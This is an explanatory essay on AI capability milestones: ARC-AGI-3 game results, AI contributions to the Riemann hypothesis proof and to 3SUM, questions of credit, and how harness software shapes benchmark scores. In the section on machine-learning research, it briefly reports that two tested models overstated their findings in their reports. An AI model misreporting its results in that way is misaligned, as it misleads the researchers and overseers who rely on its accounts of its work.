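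A LessWrong user, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and below 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", arguing that ARC Prize chose a measure that guarantees people a high score and severely penalizes any system that does slightly worse. They have a point about the 100%, which reflects the games more than people's ability. But the squaring in the scoring formula doesn't explain the low AI scores. A model that finished every level within the permitted number of actions would get at least 4%, so the models that scored below 1% must have failed to finish most levels.

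### How models failed in the spring

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. The next two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 records of their play, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common mistakes.

The models often identified what an action did but not why it mattered. In the paint game, Opus found within six moves that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never combined these into a plan to copy the picture. It scored zero on the game, which eight of 11 people finished.

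The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. Models also compared new games to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A vague visual resemblance was enough to make a model use its moves to test rules from the wrong game.

Sometimes a model completed a level with a mistaken theory, and the success reinforced the theory. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, based on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

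These are the mistakes one would expect from systems that rely heavily on familiar patterns, but poor perception may have contributed. Models normally receive each frame as rows of numbers rather than the picture a person sees. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on the games. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it better software but kept the frames in the same format. However, the software let the model run code on its record of earlier frames, which may have made it easier to see what had changed, so the experiment doesn't settle whether poor perception or reliance on familiar patterns was the bigger problem.

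### GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose over the summer, to 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. It achieved this score with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Its best score with ARC Prize's simpler standard software was 62.7%.

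ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a run that scored 98.6% with human play. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because even an AI that could solve a game would probably need to explore much more. Instead, it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

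Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes recorded where each control was, which way the player faced and what it was carrying. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense. Astra wrote down the rules it found and used them to plan, whereas Opus 4.7 had seen effects without finding a rule.

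In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what it saw. The human players had no such tools, so the test doesn't compare Astra fairly with people, but it shows the model building a method for one unfamiliar game.

By mid-November, the scores were 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. In the ARC Prize competition, where systems have to run offline, the best score on the games was 72.56%, so the grand prize for that track is still unclaimed.

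### What Astra was efficient with

Astra used fewer actions than people did, but the scoring doesn't count how much a player thinks before acting. A person with 90 minutes for about nine games may reasonably press a key to see what happens instead of reasoning about it first, especially since the $5 reward for finishing didn't depend on the number of moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. This difference may not last, because prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall quickly.

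The number of actions is also only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it measures experience within the game but not the knowledge that a model brings from training. People bring a lot of knowledge too, though they learned it from far fewer words. Astra could therefore learn a new game in fewer actions than a person and still be less intelligent by Chollet's definition. For an employer, the number of actions may matter more than the training, since someone else has already paid for the training.

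The more serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar. Scores for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models all rose from below 1% to above 97% within eight months of the test's release. General progress in reasoning could explain this, but so could practice on large numbers of similar games. Developers could learn the format from the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate lookalikes to train on. The private games have different mechanics, so training on close copies of the public ones would have limited benefit. A company that generated enough varied games might still cover many of the private mechanics.

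Other evidence makes it unlikely that practice on similar problems explains everything. Astra improved as much as the best college students did in Li and colleagues' text games with invented rules, and in Epoch AI's board game it exploited a card whose power earlier models had missed. Models of the same generation have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The best models of late 2026 can probably work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small worlds with clear feedback, though nobody outside the companies can say how unfamiliar the rules were.

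### Uneven results

Success on one kind of new problem often didn't extend to another. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in July 2026, but only 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It had also settled a longstanding mathematical conjecture, and OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by the low score. As the title indicates, part of the problem was the software around the model, but tripling 7.78% would give only about 23%, still far below the puzzle score.

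The same split appears among models from late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On the games, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles in October and 5.81% on the games. Differences in test software may explain some of the gap in game scores, but a forecaster could not have told from the puzzle scores alone which of these models could learn a new game.

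A small change to a familiar situation can also cause errors, as the altered menus did in Li and colleagues' games. This is a milder form of GPT-5.5's error with Breakout, because in both cases the system relied on a surface feature whose meaning had changed. Opus 5 handled such changes better than Sonnet 5, so stronger models seem less prone to this kind of error. But an average can hide rare failures, which may matter more to an employer.

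### Outside the grid

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games are much simpler than the real world. An action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite winning condition. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, and most games take a person only a few minutes.

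An AI editor's job has none of these advantages. The same joke may work in one video and fail in the next, for reasons that have nothing to do with the edit. The editor gets no signal that a video is finished, and the owner may not know what they want until they see it. If viewers slowly lose interest, the editor first has to notice the problem. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the aim, but someone has already chosen it and built a world in which a person can find and reach it.

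The games also can't show whether AI can solve new problems that defeat people, because ARC Prize removed every game that fewer than two of its testers could finish. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should come closer to measuring this. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. It may be much harder to score, because designers can't write an answer key for an idea that nobody has had yet. With a game, they know in advance what counts as winning and can compare a system's moves with a person's.

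## What counts as scientific discovery by an AI system, and has it happened?

Mathematics partly avoids the problem of the missing answer key, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has seen before. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

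The proof is certainly a discovery, but it is harder to decide whether an AI system made it autonomously, because Alpöge chose the problem and set the early direction.

### Steps in a discovery

A discovery usually involves choosing a question, forming an idea, designing and running tests, interpreting the results, checking the conclusion, and judging whether it matters. Machines have long done some of these steps. AGI Society cites the Robot Scientist of 2009 as an example of autonomous discovery. Ross King and colleagues built the machine, called Adam, by connecting reasoning software to laboratory robots.

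Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes carry the instructions for them. Adam proposed candidate genes, picked yeast strains that lacked them, grew the strains under different conditions, and worked out which proposals the growth measurements supported. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King's team then confirmed its conclusions by hand.

Adam carried out most of the steps of scientific discovery, in that it generated hypotheses, tested them and interpreted the results. But it was very narrow. The team had chosen the question and given Adam a model of yeast's chemistry, and every hypothesis it could generate took the form "this gene encodes that enzyme".

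The difficulty of each step also varies by problem. Choosing a question takes no effort when it is already well known, like the Riemann hypothesis, which is 167 years old and carries a million-dollar prize. In much of biology, noticing that something odd deserves an explanation may take most of the effort.

### Levels of autonomy and Einstein's problem

One kind of standard ranks systems by how much they do without people. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels. A "tool" does a specific task, such as summarising papers, under direct supervision. An "analyst" handles longer pieces of work, such as modelling a dataset, with less supervision. A "scientist" carries out the main stages of research itself, from hypothesis to conclusion, and suggests what to study next.

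A single level can hide how much a system's role varies. Claude was something like an assistant at the start of the work on the Riemann hypothesis and was well ahead of Alpöge by the end. A more detailed scale from Epoch AI avoids this problem by dividing the work of an AI company's researchers into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The ratings can show that a system is good at running experiments but bad at choosing them, although they are Epoch AI's own estimates.

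Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead suggested a test of originality. An AI system would have only the knowledge people had in the early twentieth century, and would pass if it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

In this test, physicists know what the system should find, but the system can't have memorised the answer. The system could also check its answer against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference.

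The test would be difficult to run. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. There is also much less surviving text from before 1915 than the trillions of tokens that current models train on, so a system might fail because it had too little training data to reason well about anything.

It also matters how much of the answer the request gives away. Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's gravity and his own special theory of relativity, and from the thought that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. He later needed an unfamiliar geometry of curved spaces, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find. A tester who asks for a theory of gravity based on curved space has already given the system much of the answer. And if the system proposed ten thousand theories, someone would have to decide whether it gets credit for including the right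 one or only for identifying it.

The Riemann hypothesis was a different sort of challenge. Everyone already agreed on the question and on what would count as an answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A simple estimate, which gives each whole number x a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, comes to about 78,630, an error of roughly 130. The Riemann Hypothesis, in the version that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the easiest to understand, is that the error for numbers up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

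Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine the size of the error. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one particular line.

AI systems worked towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August, Anthropic announced that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem by proving that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the critical line, up from 41.6%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it to keep going. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for these approaches to prove the full hypothesis.

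In October, an AI system proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Alpöge's timeline of his own work starts with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of who did what. He planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar setting where the ideas might settle the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

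Alpöge gives one example for other mathematicians. The work in the simplified setting suggested linking several theta lifts, which are a known operation in number theory. For a sum with X terms, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, or a thousand for a sum with a million terms. Alpöge expected this to astonish his colleagues. He says there were tens of such moments.

Alpöge works for Anthropic and was describing its product, so his account may be generous to Claude. But he also had a reason to emphasise his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics, and he played it down.

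Checking the proof required almost no mathematical insight, because it is a program of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which every definition and step is explicit enough for software to verify. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they have full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Two tools confirmed that the program proves exactly that statement, and several separate checking programs accepted every step. Claude wrote one of these checkers, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. The verification doesn't depend on that checker, because Lean's official checker and several from other people agreed with it.

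The proof's length makes it hard to understand. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At 50 lines to a page, that is still about 1,500 pages of code.

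### A proof that people could digest

A result from October advanced human understanding much more. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many computer scientists assumed that nobody could reduce the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

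Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical benefit is tiny. Even if the method added no overhead, solving 3SUM on a million numbers would take only about 1% fewer steps. But the theoretical consequences are large, because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

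Claude discovered the algorithm. Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. Claude's method takes a multiplication algorithm from 1982 and leaves out the operations needed only for the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other algebraic identities, and failed. The identity behind the 1982 algorithm had the right structure.

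The two then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and derived further consequences. Claude checked the main results in Lean. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

People also did much of the work before Claude started. Over many years, computer scientists had proved that if one of these problems has a faster algorithm, so do many others. They did this mostly to show that problems were hard, but the same proofs extended Claude's improvement from one small problem to a whole family of them. The importance of the result therefore depended on these proofs, though nearly every scientific discovery relies on earlier ones.

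Google DeepMind's result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture involved more explicit guidance. In ordinary arithmetic, a whole number such as 12 can be written as a product of primes in only one way. This fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how far it fails. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often different class groups occur. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 had proved one case, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

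### In the laboratory

Outside mathematics, an idea usually has to hold up in physical tests. In November 2026, OpenAI had its GPT-6 models design proteins to bind to chosen targets, using reasoning and code rather than specialised training in biology. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs based on GPT-6.2's work, or about 11%, bound to their targets.

Even an 11% success rate can be useful in protein design, because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and keep the few that work. According to OpenAI, specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so GPT-6.2 did not do every step of the design alone. Binding is only an early requirement for a drug, which must also be safe and do something useful in the body.

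Robin, an older system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, did more of the planning and analysis around an experiment. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) set it to work on the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It then proposed drugs to try and a way to test them. People carried out the experiments on cells in dishes. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up, and settled on ripasudil, a drug doctors already used for glaucoma.

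Robin proposed an idea and then used the result of testing it to propose a new one, which none of the proofs required in quite the same way. But nobody had shown that ripasudil helps patients with the disease, and the discovery is clearly more modest than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

| Case | Question | Idea | Testing and interpretation | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes, 2009 | People | Adam | Adam | People, by hand |
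| Robin, 2025 | People | Robin | People ran the experiments; Robin planned and analysed them | Follow-up experiments |
| 3SUM, 2026 | People | Claude | Claude, then the two authors | Lean and the authors |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | People | Alpöge at first, then mostly Claude | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and other checkers |
| Proteins, 2026 | People | GPT-6.2 and specialised models | Laboratory tests | Laboratory tests |
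| Cohen–Lenstra, 2026 | People | Gemini agents, with guidance from Pagano | Gemini agents and Pagano | A computer, for the main theorems |

For a proof, "testing" an idea means finding out whether it leads anywhere.

In every case, people chose the question and decided that an answer would matter. AI companies tend to pick problems that are already famous. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a 1970s conjecture about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both companies probably worked on the conjecture more because it was famous than because of any judgement by their models.

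Claude's work in August is a partial exception. Someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it improved a different result. But that result was also well known, and mathematicians had been raising the percentage in it for decades.

### Who gets the credit?

Alman and Vassilevska Williams name Claude as the discoverer in the abstract of their 3SUM paper, but they list only themselves as authors and take full responsibility for the contents. A graduate student who had made the same contribution would have been listed as an author. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), Anthropic lists Claude as an author, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

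Part of the disagreement is that an author normally gets credit for the ideas and also answers for the mistakes. The mathematicians who worked with Claude think it can earn the credit, but it's hard to see how it could answer for mistakes, since nobody can damage its career or ask it to make amends.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. Lean makes responsibility a less pressing concern than it once was, because nobody has to vouch for the theorem. But Lean doesn't check everything readers care about. On 6 October, OpenAI released a batch of results. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) puts the number at 372, and Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) puts it at 722 manuscripts. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture,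 which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found that the citations were often irrelevant and that she couldn't read the paper without help from an AI.

A separate dispute concerns where an AI's ideas come from. The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had informed the company's work. If they had, some of the ideas that people attribute to the model would have come from its users. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they can't see what a model trained on or had in its context.

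### Research without a checker

Much of science lacks the clear results that proofs and binding tests give. Several studies in 2026 tested AI systems on machine-learning research, where a project can go wrong without anyone noticing.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. This method trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the paper on this method, and they could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Epoch AI then compared the improvement from their best method with the improvement from the human one. For example, if the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, a model whose own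 method reached 43 would get 15%.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their reports. Owen (2026), the full report of the same name, answers the question in its title with a plain no. Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only obstacle.

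The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget who hadn't read the paper might also have achieved very little. Testing a few people under the same conditions would show how bad 15% is.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less precise goal. They took the central questions of two good unpublished papers, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer each, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the papers the agents wrote.

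Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard on an answer that differs from theirs. But few people would be better at noticing a shallow answer. The pattern also matches what AI researchers told Owen (2024) in interviews for *Automation of AI R&D*. They expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

In November, Epoch AI tried six newer models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Human graders scoring the results against that standard gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two do about equally well on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled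 existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

That last weakness may be the most revealing. An AI system working on mathematics can judge its own work poorly and still succeed, because Lean will reject a bad proof. When the system has to judge whether an experiment was convincing, overconfidence ruins the result. All three studies found that systems had much more trouble with this kind of judgement than with doing the work.

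The amount of effort may also explain some of the difference. According to OpenAI figures given by Shepherd, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents running at once for 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. OpenAI had groups of agents explore different versions of the problem and passed useful results between them. None of the machine-learning studies ran on that scale. But it is also easier to make good use of that much effort when a checker can reliably tell which agents have succeeded.

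These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Has it happened?

If the milestone is an original scientific insight, AI passed it in 2026. Experts told AISI in 2025 that the lack of such insights was a major shortcoming, but the systems they were describing could not do what Claude did in October and November. It's no longer plausible that the models only rearrange what they have read, unless the best mathematicians do the same. Moshkovitz disliked almost everything about how OpenAI's model wrote up its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but she said it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Alpöge's astonishment at the chain of theta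 lifts is similar evidence.

Claude probably needed Alpöge for that problem in November, but needing help doesn't rule out discovery. Most scientists need colleagues, and students still get credit for discoveries when a supervisor suggested the problem and the first approach, as good supervisors often do.

Requiring the discovery to be autonomous makes the milestone harder to reach. None of the cases in the table meets the full definition, because people chose every question, and in two of the three proofs a mathematician also guided the work. The Riemann proof also doesn't clearly satisfy Marcus and Brundage's ninth task, which requires a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human involvement.

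The evidence best fits the more limited claim that AI can now make major discoveries where something outside the model can reliably check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Mathematics and algorithms are the clearest examples, and protein binding can also be tested, though more slowly. Parts of AI research may be testable too, which could matter a great deal for timelines. It's not obvious that there is a similar test for deciding which of a company's experiments deserve another year of funding.

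According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, many benchmarks over the past year have shown agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Some people concluded that AI was about to automate its own development, but the benchmarks had left out the open-ended part of that work. Proofs call for the same caution because they are a very impressive but unrepresentative sample of what scientists do.

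Many mathematicians have a different objection, which would remain even if AI solved every open problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that solving them was only ever a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also quotes a lecture in which Tao asks mathematicians to give less prestige to being first and more to "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

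A proof is worth less if nobody understands it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gave other mathematicians methods they could use elsewhere, and 17 million lines of Lean don't do that by themselves. Aaronson expects it will take people years to reconstruct the ideas.

But this is mostly an objection to stopping at the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams turned Claude's algorithm into something other specialists can read and extend. AI may also do some of the work of making proofs understandable, as Anthropic's much shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests, although shortening the code does not by itself explain the proof. Understanding also matters less in fields where people mainly want the result. For example, many drugs have helped patients even though nobody knew why they worked.

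Understanding does matter for choosing what to work on next. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving because they understood how much of number theory depended on it. None of these cases tested whether an AI system could find such a question for itself. Someone could test this by giving a system a field and a budget but no question, and leaving it alone for a year. The results would be hard to judge, because outside experts could probably spot trivial work at once but might need a decade to recognise the best of it.

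## Does a capability count if it depends on software around the model?

Before leaving an AI system alone with a field of science for a year, someone would have to choose its harness, the software that determines whether the model can run programs, how it keeps notes, and what happens when its context window fills up. These choices can affect a result as much as the choice of model does. In the clearest example, ARC Prize tested one model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses.

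### One model, two scores

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model sees the state of the game and replies with a move. It can add notes to its reply and carry them forward for the rest of the game. The reasoning it writes before each reply, which users don't see, disappears after each move.

The second harness, called the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

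| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

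Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same level of effort, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall and used 49% fewer tokens.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Preserved reasoning can't easily explain this, because there is little to preserve when reasoning is off, so the adapter's handling of the rest of the conversation probably mattered too. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so luck may explain some of the small differences in the table, but it could hardly explain a 60-point difference.

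### What GPT-5.6 Sol had forgotten

OpenAI had run a similar experiment in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on the games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI then turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

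Sol had done badly partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move, leaving it with only its past moves and some brief notes. It had to work out the game again each turn, which took a long time and made it hard to follow a plan.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. A whole game can take hundreds of moves, so by the later levels the harness had dropped the messages in which Sol worked out the rules.

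OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus had played different games and used the standard harness, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. Chollet told the site that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he would accept if everyone clearly reported settings and costs.

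### Two questions about the same model

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* said that official scores would not use a harness, because a future AGI would not need outside help designed for each task. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter, and labels them separately because the two serve different purposes. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer made for it.

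A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. In the results from 4 December, Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, so the gap between the two models was 2.5 points with adapters and 20.5 points without them. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

The model and the harness both contributed to the improvement, though TNW credited the harness instead of the model in its headline. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing the model added 55 points. Changing the harness then added another 37.

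It is also debatable which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. A human player remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and the adapter comes closer to that. But the standard harness tests whether a model writes down the right information, which matters in any job with handovers. Neither score measures whether Astra would retain anything about a game a month later.

### Why the whole system might be what counts

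An accountant can be skilled and still need a spreadsheet and a folder of old invoices. People have long used notebooks to extend their memories, so it seems arbitrary to forbid an AI system to do the same.

Companies also deliver AI to users with a harness around it. TNW objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. That is true for developers who buy access to the model alone, but people who use ChatGPT or Codex also get the retained reasoning and compaction. If an AI editor with good notes can replace a human editor, the effect on the human editor is the same whether the skill is in the model's weights or in a text file.

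The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps, began as software outside GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and released it as o1, a model that reasons without being told to. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harness research to be built into models in the same way. A capability that depends on a harness may therefore be an early sign that models will later have it on their own.

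NVIDIA's AVO suggests that a good harness can be useful in very different fields. AVO is a programming agent with a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. It first worked for seven days on attention kernels, the low-level code that runs a central part of a language model on a graphics chip. It explored more than 500 ideas and wrote code up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, an established alternative.

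NVIDIA then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3. Using Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels of the public games with a perfect score, while ARC Prize had reported about 30% for Opus 5 on its own. NVIDIA warns that this difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, since the tests used different games and settings. VISTA, a harness designed for the games, also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, and NVIDIA used some of its ideas to connect its own agent to them. So the software for long tasks was easy to apply to a new field, but Opus 5 may not have needed it there.

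### Long contexts and good notes

If software around the model counts, continual learning might not require changing the weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that in-context learning may be enough. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether that prediction came true depends largely on whether notes and long contexts count as continual learning.

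Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI progress, calculated that a context window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens (about 22,500 words) a day. Nesov considers this more than enough to get from the first day in a job to knowing what one is doing, provided that the work is mostly text. The model wouldn't need perfect recall. It could keep the skills but forget the exact words, like a person who read a book a year ago.

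At that rate, today's million-token windows would last 33 days. But agents often use far more than 30,000 tokens a day. An agent that did ten tasks a day and used 500,000 tokens on each would fill Nesov's window in three days.

A proposal called prosaic continual learning combines long contexts with notes that the model writes after each task. Short memories, such as a company's preference for German, always stay in the context window, while detailed documentation goes on a disk, where the model can look it up.

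Suppose a model does ten tasks a day and each produces 1,000 tokens of memories. If half of its million-token context window is free for memories, that half fills in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can use the memories and shorten them. This is an advantage over updating the weights, because changes to an old model's weights don't automatically carry over to a new one.

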